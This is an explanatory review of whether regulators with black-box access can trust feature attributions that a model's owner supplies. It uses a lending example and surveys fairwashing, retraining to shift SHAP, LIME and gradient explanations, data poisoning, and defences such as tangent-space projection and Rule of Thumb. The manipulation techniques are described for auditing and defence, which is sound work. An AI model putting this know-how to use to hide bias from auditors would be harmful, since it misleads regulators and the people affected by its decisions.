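# Can auditors trust a model's explanations when the owner controls training and they have only black-box access?

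## Who controls what when a model is explained to an auditor

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, and most of these models are too complicated for anyone to see why they reached a particular decision. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have built methods that produce explanations of a trained model's individual decisions. Some of them have proposed that companies use these explanations to meet legal transparency duties, but it is less clear how far the law requires such explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found no general duty to explain in the European Union's data protection regulation, and only a limited duty, for high-risk systems, in the then-draft AI Act.

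Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans, keeps the model secret and uses it to grant or refuse applications. A regulator suspects that the model disadvantages one group of applicants. The regulator can submit real or invented applications and read the decisions, and the lender explains each refusal, for instance by saying that a low income counted most. The lender is the owner, which trains the model, runs it and answers the auditor. The regulator is the auditor, though a contracted firm or a group of users could also fill that role. Researchers say the auditor has black-box access, meaning that it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (its internal numbers), code or training data. The problem is to determine what the regulator can conclude from the lender's explanations when the lender could have retrained the model, or replaced the explanation, to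 look acceptable.

Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. For example, a company that builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it has every reason to give them the most helpful explanation it can. A refused loan is an adversarial context. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it gains from an explanation that leaves nothing to contest. Many lenders may explain their decisions honestly, but an audit has to work on those that do not. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote decision service to a club bouncer who may lie about why he turned a guest away. They prove that a single explanation cannot expose such a lie.

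### How a decision becomes an explanation

Most of the explanations in this literature are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its influence on one decision. Suppose, unrealistically, that the lender's whole model is a short formula:

score = 30 + 0.8 × income − 1.0 × debt − 5 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. The lender grants the loan at a score of 40 or more. An applicant who earns 30, owes 14 and has missed two payments scores 30 + 24 − 14 − 10 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan.

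*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the features. If the average applicant earns 40, owes 10 and has missed one payment, the average score is 47 and the gap to explain is −17. For a linear formula with independent features, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

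| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | SHAP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Debt | 14 | 10 | −1.0 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −5.0 | −5 |

The shares add up to −17, as they must. In a more complicated model, the effect of learning one feature depends on which others are already known, so SHAP averages over every order in which the features could be learned. This rule comes from cooperative game theory, where it is called the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive attribution with all three of these properties: the shares sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

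The input gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It is an older idea, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied to image-classifying neural networks. For the lender's formula, the gradient is the column of weights, the same for every applicant. It ranks missed payments first, while SHAP ranks income first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change and SHAP measures distance from the average applicant. The gradient also depends on units. If income were in euros instead of thousands of euros, its weight would shrink to 0.0008.

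*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the third common method. LIME generates many variants of the input, collects the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few features. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g departs from the real model f on the variants, π gives more weight to variants close to the original input, and Ω penalises complexity. A linear fit to the raw numbers would recover the three weights in the lender's formula, but if the model is curved, the fit is an approximation that holds only near the original input.

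A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. Any one of three changes would have been enough for the refused applicant: an income 12,500 euros higher, debts 10,000 euros lower, or a clean payment record. All three explanations are true, and the lender chooses which one to send. Real models leave the lender far more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in a standard credit dataset with 20 features.

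SHAP also gives the lender some choice, because its values depend on the group with which the applicant is compared. If that group's average income were 30 instead of 40, and its debts and missed payments were as before, income would receive a share of zero. The refusal would then seem to rest only on debt and missed payments, even though the model and the decision had not changed. Bordt and colleagues conclude that there is no true explanation against which an examiner could check the one supplied. A regulator could narrow the choice by prescribing the method and the comparison group, which would determine the SHAP values for a given model and applicant. The lender could still choose among many models of similar accuracy, and these can yield different explanations.

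### Who does the computing

A supplied explanation is one that the model's owner computes and hands over. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) calls the two parties the explanation provider and the explanation recipient, and gives a bank and a loan applicant as an example. An auditor-computed explanation is one that the auditor works out from the model's answers to queries the auditor chooses. For example, a regulator could take a refused loan application, send the model a few thousand variants of it and run LIME on the replies. The regulator, rather than the lender, then chooses the method, settings and comparison group.

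Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner must be able to query the model even to check whether the supplied explanations have anything to do with its decisions, and that an examiner who can do so should test the decisions directly and ignore the explanations. They concede that such tests may look much like explanation algorithms, but the examiner designs and runs them. They leave open how much anyone can establish by queries alone. An explanation the auditor computes is built entirely from replies that came through the owner's interface, so the owner still controls the model and the replies, though no longer the explanation step.

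The phrase "black box" causes confusion because people apply it to both explanation methods and auditors. A black-box explanation method, such as LIME, uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method, such as the input gradient, needs the weights. The lender can run either kind. If it runs LIME on its own model and sends the result to the regulator, the regulator still has only an explanation supplied by the lender. The lender can also send gradients, which a regulator with black-box access cannot recompute exactly. If the lender returns scores, the regulator could estimate the gradients by making small changes to an application, such as raising the income slightly, and observing how the score changes. If the lender returns only "granted" or "refused", a small change will almost never alter the decision.

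LIME faces the same obstacle because, as Noppel (2026) points out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, it needs probabilities and not just decisions. By default it also takes about 2,000 queries to explain one decision, which is a burden if the owner limits queries or charges for them. Noppel adds that an outside auditor queries a system rather than a model, so the reply may depend on preprocessing and several models, and the auditor usually cannot separate them.

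### Four levels of control

Noppel's dissertation, which deals with attacks on explanations, sorts attackers by what they can change: inputs, training data, the model or the whole system.

A party that controls inputs can change individual cases before they reach the model. Applicants can do this with their own forms, as can anyone able to intercept the forms on the way. A party that controls training data can add or alter examples that another party then uses to train a model. A broker who sells repayment records to lenders would have this kind of control. Researchers call its misuse data poisoning, and Noppel describes the use of data poisoning against explanations as largely unexplored.

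Someone who controls the model can change its weights and sometimes its whole design. Noppel names several parties who could have this control: one that publishes or sells a finished model, an intruder who replaces the model in use, and a company that trains models for clients as a service. They usually have to keep the model accurate, since a client who tests it may reject it if its accuracy has dropped. Someone who controls the system controls every step between the application and the reply, including the one that computes the explanation. That person can compute explanations from a different model than the one that makes the decisions, or overwrite the outputs. Whoever runs the service has this control, which in the loan example means the lender.

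Earlier schemes classified attackers' capabilities differently. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sorted attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* (2024), listed inputs, model and system, treated data poisoning as an indirect way of manipulating the model, and ranked system control as the strongest capability. The dissertation gives training data its own level and withdraws the ranking. It calls system control and data poisoning "incomparable" because someone who controls the system can change the model, the explanations and every output, but cannot alter the training data on another party's premises, which is all a data poisoner can do. Noppel still regards system control as rather powerful by comparison.

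Even when the lender is honest, someone who tampers with its training data can have a more lasting effect than someone who breaks into its servers. An intruder on the servers could rewrite explanations, but only until the lender rebuilt the system and trained a new model. A broker who supplied altered records could influence the new model too, and the lender would then vouch for it in good faith.

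A dishonest lender can use all of these routes because it trains, runs and explains the model, and so holds all four levels. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) starts from a similar case, in which a company that screens job applicants fully controls both the model and how the explanations are set up. Experiments in which the attacker controls the model are therefore direct evidence about what such an owner could do, but much weaker evidence about the broker, who does not control the model.

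### What the auditor wants to establish

If the regulator receives a refusal with SHAP values attached, it may want to know whether the explanation was computed from the deployed model, whether it describes that model faithfully, and whether the model is acceptable. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The lender might have computed the SHAP values on a milder model that it keeps for this purpose. The values could be calculated correctly, but an auditor can't tell from them alone whether they came from the model that refused the applicant.

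Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model it describes, and an explanation can be unfaithful even when no one intends to deceive. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define faithfulness precisely for explanations that consist of a simple classifier and a region around the input where it should hold. They measure the share of cases in that region on which the classifier and the model disagree, and require this share to be low for most inputs. SHAP falls outside their definition because it doesn't come with a clear region. They consider passing this check necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways.

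The standards for judging whether the model is acceptable come from outside it. A common one in lending is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write demographic parity as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ = 1 stands for a granted loan and A for the applicant's group. If the lender grants 600 of 1,000 applications from group a and 450 of 1,000 from group b, the gap is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points. If these are random samples, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

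Such a gap can exist without appearing in the attributions. The lender's formula does not use group membership. If members of group b earn less on average, the formula will still refuse them more often, and every explanation will list income, debt and missed payments. Whether the gap is wrongful is a separate question. Other criteria take account of who actually repays, and Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that several of these criteria cannot all hold when repayment rates differ between the groups.

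A gap of zero in outcomes also doesn't show that a model treats two groups alike. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants, identical except for their group, who both get the loan, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. If the lender's form asks for the group and its replies include scores, a regulator can test for this by sending the same application twice with only the group changed and comparing the scores. The test would miss a model that uses postal code as a proxy for the group.

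The regulator can measure the demographic parity gap without any explanations, using only decisions and group membership. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test decisions directly. But the measurement is useful only if the same model answers both the regulator and customers, and an owner who controls the whole system can use a different model to answer the regulator.

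## What an owner can change by retraining the model

An owner can retrain a model to change its explanations without changing its decisions about real people. Explanations depend on how the output would change if a feature took a different value, and many of these altered cases never occur in practice. An auditor who tests the model on real cases learns only how it treats those cases.

### Two scoring rules that agree on every applicant

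Suppose the lender's form records group membership as z, which is 1 for group a and 0 for group b. It also records a harmless-looking feature p, which is 1 for applications to the northern branch and 0 for applications to the southern one. In the lender's data, everyone in group a applied in the north and everyone in group b in the south, so z and p always coincide. The lender could use either of two rules, with income rescaled to run from 0 to 10:

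Rule A: score = 0.8z + 0.1 × income

Rule B: score = 0.8p + 0.1 × income

At an income of 5, a member of group a scores 1.3 and a member of group b scores 0.5, whichever rule the lender uses. The rules give the same result for every applicant, so the lender refuses the same people under each rule, and the accuracy and demographic parity gap are the same.

The two rules have different attributions. With the features in the order z, p, income, the gradient is (0.8, 0, 0.1) for rule A and (0, 0.8, 0.1) for rule B. The usual version of SHAP, which fills in each feature without regard to the others, gives a similar result. If half the applicants belong to each group, then for an applicant from group b, SHAP attributes 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.4 to z under rule A and to p under rule B. A regulator who reads the explanations of rule B will conclude that the branch mattered and group membership did not.

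Each explanation correctly describes its own formula. The formulas give different results only for someone with z = 1 and p = 0, a member of group a who applied in the south, and the data contain no such person. Because nothing in these data favors one feature over the other, an honest lender could end up with rule B by chance, but a lender that wants clean explanations can choose it on purpose.

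Implementation invariance, a formal requirement on attributions, does not rule this out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as the requirement that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. Rules A and B are not functionally equivalent, because they give different scores to the applicant who does not exist, so a method can satisfy the requirement and still attribute the score to z in one and to p in the other.

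Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. (Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair.) They assume that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the space of all D input features. In the loan example, D is 3 and d is 2, because income varies freely while z and p move together. Under this assumption, for any classifier and any explanation its owner would like to show, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the data surface and whose gradient differs from the desired explanation by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

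The bound comes from counting the directions in which the classifier's slope is fixed. Agreement on the data surface fixes the slope in the d directions along the surface but leaves it free in the D − d perpendicular directions, where it can match the desired explanation exactly. Anders and colleagues scale all slopes to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each fixed direction adds a squared error of at most 1, and the mean squared error over all D features is at most d/D. For images with 10,000 pixel values that vary in only 100 independent ways, the error is at most 0.01. For the lender's three features, the bound is two thirds, which is too loose to be useful, but a single free direction was still enough to shift the explanation entirely from z to p.

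The theorem covers gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a prediction's score backwards through a neural network. It does not cover LIME or SHAP, and it shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Anders and colleagues also ran experiments on models they controlled. Their image classifiers produced explanations close to the chosen ones while their outputs stayed roughly the same, on both training and test data. In a small credit example, two classifiers gave the same output on all the data, but one's explanations pointed to gender and the other's to different features.

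### What a retrained model has to preserve

Features in real data seldom coincide perfectly, and a retrained model will usually differ a little from the original. Noppel defines two standards that a manipulated model might have to meet in order to pass ordinary tests. It is ε-accurate if its test accuracy falls short of an honestly trained model's by no more than ε:

accuracy(honest) − accuracy(manipulated) ≤ ε

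(The dissertation prints the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its definition in words.) A manipulated model is ε-agreeing if it and the honest model give different decisions in at most a share ε of cases:

P(manipulated(x) ≠ honest(x)) ≤ ε

Agreement is a stricter standard than accuracy. Suppose the honest model classifies 90% of applicants correctly and the manipulated one 89%. Their accuracies differ by only 1 percentage point, but if they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 21% of applicants. If the models disagree about at most 1% of applicants, their accuracies can differ by at most 1 point. Noppel considers accuracy the more reasonable standard in most situations, and agreement more suitable when the manipulated model replaces one already in use, whose users might notice a change.

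An owner can meet both standards and still change a lot about the model. The standards compare only decisions, so the scores behind those decisions can change. They are also averages, so the changed decisions can be concentrated in one group. Among 10,000 applicants, 1% disagreement means 100 changed decisions, and if all of these fall within a minority of 500 people, one in five members of that group gets a different result. When a tester measures the standards on real cases, neither limits what the model does on other inputs. A tester could demand agreement on every possible combination of features, which would distinguish rule A from rule B, but most of those combinations would not describe real people.

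A regulator is in an even weaker position. It can measure the model's accuracy only if it learns which borrowers repaid. To measure agreement, it needs an honest model to compare with, and the lender may never have trained one.

Models of equal accuracy can have very different explanations even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues repeated an audit in which journalists at The Markup had trained a model to imitate Amazon's product rankings. Two versions, both random forests (models that combine many decision trees), predicted the rankings with 69% accuracy. Whether the brand belonged to Amazon accounted for 85% of total feature importance in one and 26% in the other, where a column of random noise accounted for another 23%.

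Surveys of deliberate manipulation cover all the common kinds of explanation. By 2023, Baniecki and Biecek had listed experiments in which researchers changed models to produce misleading explanations from gradients and their variants, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM (a heat map drawn from a late layer of an image network), LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. The researchers kept each model's predictions close to the original ones and measured how much the explanations changed. They used images and records about credit, income, crime and reoffending. Noppel's later overview adds a case with models designed to explain themselves.

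LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to manipulation because they query the model on artificial variants of a case, many of which do not resemble real applicants. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can decide real cases by race but respond to the artificial variants so that both methods attribute its decisions to an irrelevant feature.

An owner may have honest reasons to retrain a model to improve its explanations. Some developers train a model towards explanations that experts consider right, for instance so that an image classifier relies on the object rather than the background. Noppel warns that this training is so similar to manipulation that it can result in manipulation by accident. The explanation may look right while the model still uses the background.

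### Choosing among honest explanations

An owner may not need to retrain anything, because explanation methods often disagree about the same model even when used honestly. Sarpong and Commey cite a study that compared how six attribution methods ranked the features behind the same prediction, across four tasks. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a certain small set of reasonable requirements, so better engineering will not remove every disagreement.

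*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes how a provider can manipulate an explanation by switching to another method, changing a method's settings, or rerunning a method that involves chance until it produces a convenient result. The paper applies a range of counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account and another only the entry for other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including sex. By switching algorithms, a provider could bring any feature into the explanation.

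The choice of explanation affects how people judge the model. In a user study that Baniecki and Biecek summarise, Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people different rule-based explanations of one model. All of them matched the model closely, which was possible because its features were correlated. People trusted the model less when the explanation mentioned race or gender, and more when it mentioned features that seemed relevant to the task.

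Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone reporting attributions use a ten-item checklist to state the assumptions behind them, such as the comparison group and the meaning of an absent feature. The checklist would help a regulator notice a lender that changes its settings between applicants, but it would not reveal how many explanations the lender had computed and discarded. A regulator that prescribes the method and comparison group would also have to fix the remaining settings and the source of randomness to keep the lender from choosing among explanations.

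### Explanations that stay close to real cases

The owner's freedom to change explanations lies in directions where real data do not vary, so one remedy is to leave those directions out of the explanation. Anders and colleagues do this with tangent-space projection, which keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface.

In the loan example, z and p vary only along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The unit vector in that direction is u = (1, 1)/√2, and a gradient v projects onto it as (v · u)u. For rule A, v is (0.8, 0), so v · u = 0.8/√2 and the projection is (0.4, 0.4). For rule B, v is (0, 0.8), which has the same projection. Income varies freely, so its component stays 0.1. The two rules now have the same explanation, which includes group membership. Any two models that agree on the whole data surface will also have matching explanations, because they must have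 the same slope along it.

The regulator can learn from the projected explanation that the score rises with something that group membership and branch have in common. Behaviour on real applicants cannot establish more than this, so the regulator cannot tell from the explanation whether the lender's formula contains z or p.

The method needs gradients, which usually means access to the weights. In this example, though, a regulator that receives scores could do without gradients by comparing two realistic applicants with the same income, one from each group. The score differs by 0.8 when z and p both rise by 1, or 0.4 for each variable if the difference is split equally. Finding the right directions is harder, because the auditor has to estimate them from representative data. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes demanding when there are many features.

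SHAP has a counterpart. The usual version replaces an absent feature with values from the comparison group, whatever the other features are. The conditional version, as Sarpong and Commey explain, averages only over cases that share the known values. Under that version, learning z also reveals p. For the applicant from group b, whichever of the two comes first in the order accounts for the whole −0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each receives −0.2 on average, under rule A and rule B alike. (This assumes that income is unrelated to group.)

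Conditional averages are hard to estimate when there are many features. Rawal and colleagues object that modelling the full distribution of the data is harder than training the classifier. Baniecki and Biecek list several variants of SHAP and LIME that need less computation and draw more realistic cases, and report that these variants resisted the 2020 attack better than the standard versions did.

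### Checking the replies to artificial queries

An auditor can also use the ordinary version of LIME or SHAP and check the model's replies for signs of deception. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) consider an auditor who sees only the model's final decisions and has collected some real cases independently of the owner. The auditor records the model's decisions on these reference cases, then checks whether its reply to each artificial query is consistent with its decisions on the nearest reference cases.

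The fit score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals t/(s + t), where s is the typical distance from the query to neighbours with the same decision and t is the typical distance to neighbours with the opposite decision. If the model refuses an artificial applicant whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 3 and whose accepted neighbours are at a distance of 1, the score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. This is low because the model refused someone who most resembles the people it accepts.

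To detect deception, Carmichael and Scheirer compare these scores for artificial queries with those for held-out real cases, and raise an alarm if the artificial queries score lower by more than a set margin. To repair an explanation, they use the scores to find queries with abnormal replies, replace those queries with new ones, and run LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. On credit, crime and reoffending data, the check detected models that hid their reliance on a feature, and the repaired explanations revealed that feature.

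This works against a model that behaves differently on real and artificial cases, but it helps little with rules A and B. The impossible applicant with z = 1 and p = 0 is as far from real members of group a as from real members of group b with the same incomes, so either reply fits about equally well. An honest model could also behave erratically on strange inputs and set off the alarm, so an alarm would give the auditor grounds for further questions but wouldn't prove deceit.

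A simpler idea is to combine several methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which researchers averaged the heat maps from different methods. Altering an image to distort one method's map had much less effect on the average. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried combinations of LIME and SHAP on models that concealed bias in COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending. Some combinations detected the bias substantially better than either method alone.

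An ensemble of explanation methods helps most when its members have different weaknesses. Gradients, LIME and standard SHAP would all attribute rule B's decisions to p, and so would their average. Baniecki and Biecek also list an experiment in which researchers trained a single model to conceal unfairness from several explanation methods.

An auditor might instead score explanations for quality and reject the bad ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sets the standard that correct explanations should, on average, score higher than manipulated ones. Many quality scores may not meet this standard when the owner is dishonest. Rawal and colleagues point out that common benchmarks, like the explanation methods, alter inputs and observe the output, so a model that treats altered inputs differently could mislead both.

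### Working from recorded decisions

Rule of Thumb, the method of Rawal and colleagues, uses no artificial inputs. It needs a table of real cases and the model's decisions about them. It measures how much an observer should revise their guess about the output after learning a feature's value, whereas LIME and SHAP measure how the output responds when a feature changes.

The method gives each feature j a function f_j, and the importance of that feature for a case x is f_j(x_j). It chooses these functions so that, for any set J of known features, the model's output C(x) is approximately

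F(Σ f_j(x_j) + G), summed over the features in J

Here G is the starting guess when nothing is known about the person, and F converts the sum into a probability when the output is a decision. To fit the functions, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of features and adjusts the functions so that the remaining features predict the recorded output as well as possible. It fits the functions once for the whole dataset, then produces each explanation by looking up values.

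Rules A and B produce identical records, so Rule of Thumb must explain them identically. If its version for numerical scores hides each feature half the time and income is unrelated to group, z and p each receive a weight of 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. These weights exceed the projection's 0.4 because the method must sometimes predict the score from one of the two features without the other.

To test the method, Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the models from the 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP. On real cases, each model based its decisions on a single sensitive feature, which was race in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, a dataset on crime rates in American communities, and gender in German Credit, a set of loan records. Some models were designed to mislead LIME and others to mislead SHAP, by making one or two irrelevant features look important. This made ten experiments, with 618 explained cases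 in each experiment on COMPAS, 200 in each on Communities and Crime, and 100 in each on German Credit. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Irrelevant features | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS (race) | 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
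| Communities and Crime (race) | 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 2 | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |
| German Credit (gender) | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Rule of Thumb never gave the top rank to an irrelevant feature planted by the attack. Its misses were all on the Communities and Crime dataset, and in each it ranked another of the dataset's own features first. SHAP's best result was 35%, below the 41% of cases in which it ranked one of the two planted features first.

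A method based on prediction can easily detect what these models use, because one feature determined every recorded decision. A lender's model might combine a modest effect of race with dozens of other influences, and the experiment doesn't show how often the method would succeed in that case. Rule of Thumb also cannot distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses something correlated with race, so it is not enough for a regulator who must prove that the lender's formula contains race. The same limitation may be an advantage for a regulator concerned with unequal outcomes, since the auditor can add group membership to the table even if the model never received it. Rawal and colleagues did so with a language model that screened résumés, and found that race, gender and political orientation had negligible importance.

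Rule of Thumb's modest access requirement matters legally. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act as letting authorities see a system's datasets and its outputs on them, but normally not send it new inputs. Auditors with only this access have often trained an imitation of the system and explained that instead. An owner can dispute the result by producing another imitation that is equally accurate but has different explanations. The owner cannot raise that objection to Rule of Thumb, although the auditor still has to know that the records are genuine.

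### What each defence asks of the auditor

Adversarial training is a different kind of defence because the developer carries it out. The developer makes small, deliberately harmful changes to inputs and trains the model to handle them correctly. The explanation-aware version also penalises the model if its explanations shift. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compared several variants on image classifiers explained with Grad-CAM. Ordinary adversarial training already protected explanations very well, and in the paper's example it took about 95 seconds, while the explanation-aware versions took roughly 600. All the existing techniques tested reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points.

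This protects an honest owner against outsiders who tamper with inputs, such as an applicant who edits a scanned document, but it doesn't protect a regulator against the lender. The lender controls training, so it can skip the procedure or apply it to a model that already gives misleading explanations, which would make the misleading explanations more stable.

| Defence | What the auditor needs | Evidence against an owner who knows the defence |
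|---|---|---|
| Tangent-space projection | Gradients, usually from the weights, and representative data | A proof, if the auditor knows the data directions exactly |
| Query anomaly detection | Queries and independently collected cases | None; the owner is assumed not to know the explanation method or the time of the audit |
| Ensembles of LIME and SHAP | Queries and a comparison group | None reported |
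| Rule of Thumb | Recorded decisions on real cases, no new queries | None; the test models targeted LIME or SHAP |
| Adversarial training | Control of training | Not applicable, since the owner does the training |

None of these defences works with queries alone, though ensembles come close. The last column matters because a dishonest lender can also read the papers on these defences and could design an attack to get past them. In 2023 Baniecki and Biecek observed that many attacks on predictions had been designed to beat a particular defence, but that nobody had yet explored such attacks on explanations. In 2026 the Rule of Thumb experiment still used the attack from 2020.

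A lender that knew about the defences would find some easier to evade than others. Query anomaly detection and ensembles rely on the model's replies about artificial cases, which the lender can change without affecting its business. Tangent-space projection and Rule of Thumb rely on what the model does with real applicants. Both split importance among correlated features, so if the application form contains many proxies for group membership, each may look unimportant until the auditor adds up their shares. But the total depends on the lender's actual decisions, so to change it the lender would have to treat real applicants differently or show the auditor decisions it did not make.

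## What can be changed through poisoned training data alone

A data poisoner can add or alter training examples but does not control the training procedure. The poisoner cannot choose the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and so cannot reward the model for giving a particular explanation. The poisoner also cannot set the weights, choose the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, or change the code that computes explanations.

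A broker who sells repayment records to lenders can poison training data without controlling the training procedure, as can anyone who contributes to a shared dataset. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. The lender would also be limited to poisoning the data if an auditor fixed the training procedure and could check that the lender had followed it.

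A poisoner may know about parts of the training that it cannot control. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only change labels, and who knows what kind of model the victim will train but not the training procedure, the loss function or the weights. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything, including the weights at every training step. Assuming full knowledge makes a guarantee stronger, because it also covers attackers who know less, but it makes a successful attack less convincing, because a real broker would know much less.

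In principle, training data alone can determine what an explanation shows. Rules A and B in the previous section agree on every real applicant's score, so training on those data cannot distinguish them. With a simple linear fit, adding one record of a member of group a who applied in the south, a combination missing from the data, would determine which rule the lender gets without changing any real applicant's score. Features rarely coincide exactly in real data, so experiments are needed to find out how much a poisoner can do.

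### Experiments on attributions

Few experiments have tested whether poisoned training data alone can change a model's explanations. In 2024 Noppel and Wressnegger called it an open question whether data poisoning is relevant to attacks on explanations. Noppel repeated this in a 2026 dissertation, noting that it is not obvious how anyone would steer an explanation by changing only examples and labels. The dissertation describes two attempts.

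In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, Zhang, Gao and Su (2021) tried to change the explanations of individual test cases. They used photographs of 120 dog breeds and the medical records of 9,703 older women. From each dataset, they chose ten target cases and decided in advance what the explanations should highlight. They assumed the poisoner knows the model's design and weights.

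The number of poisoned examples varied by target but was typically below 10% of the training set. For the dog photographs, 10% would be about 1,850 images. After poisoning, the model's explanations only partly matched the intended ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the match by dividing the number of features highlighted in both explanations by the number highlighted in at least one. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.40, compared with 0.03 to 0.17 for a cruder method. If each explanation highlights 100 features, a score of 0.40 means they share 57, and a score of 0.08 means they share 15. The poisoning was meant to leave the model's classifications unchanged, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the poisoned models.

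The other attempt comes from a master's thesis, which Noppel summarises. The method altered every example in the training set, and in some settings the victim's model then gave the explanations the attacker intended. But the method was inefficient and unstable. It failed when the victim used a different model of graphics card or trained on the examples in a different order. Random data augmentation, the common practice of slightly varying the training examples, also weakened it substantially.

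A broker usually supplies only part of the data and cannot dictate the lender's hardware, so this result is reassuring about brokers. It is less reassuring about a lender that must follow a fixed training procedure, because the lender supplies all the data and may know the hardware, seed and order of the examples in advance. If the auditor makes the procedure exactly repeatable to check it, that also removes the randomness that made the attack fail. The auditor could restore some of that randomness by drawing the seed only after the lender has fixed its data. The thesis dealt with a poisoner and a separate victim, so it is unknown how much a lender would gain from knowing the training details in advance.

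The failures also don't show that better methods will fail. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes this point about attacks on predictions, whose success often depends heavily on the experimental settings, though some work in many settings and stronger ones may follow. In Noppel's work on combined attacks, poisoned data changed only the predictions, and separate alterations to each input changed the explanations. Noppel also points out that a poisoner could tamper with experts' annotations when developers train a model towards explanations the experts have marked as right, but nobody seems to have tested this.

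A newer measurement comes from federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, trained models to recognise handwritten digits while some of the clients tried to distort the explanations. They measured what proportion of the 128 most important pixels changed as a result. The table gives these proportions as pixel counts, for standard federated training and for their own method, which takes the median of the clients' explanations.

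| Share of clients that were malicious | Pixels changed, standard training | Pixels changed, median method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 49 | 2 |
| 30% | 49 | 27 |
| 40% | 49 | 49 |

The explanations hardly changed at first and then shifted abruptly. With only eight clients, however, 10% is less than one client and 20% is between one and two, so the exact thresholds mean little. In methods that share explanations, including the median method, malicious clients could also falsify the explanations they sent, which a supplier of training data cannot do.

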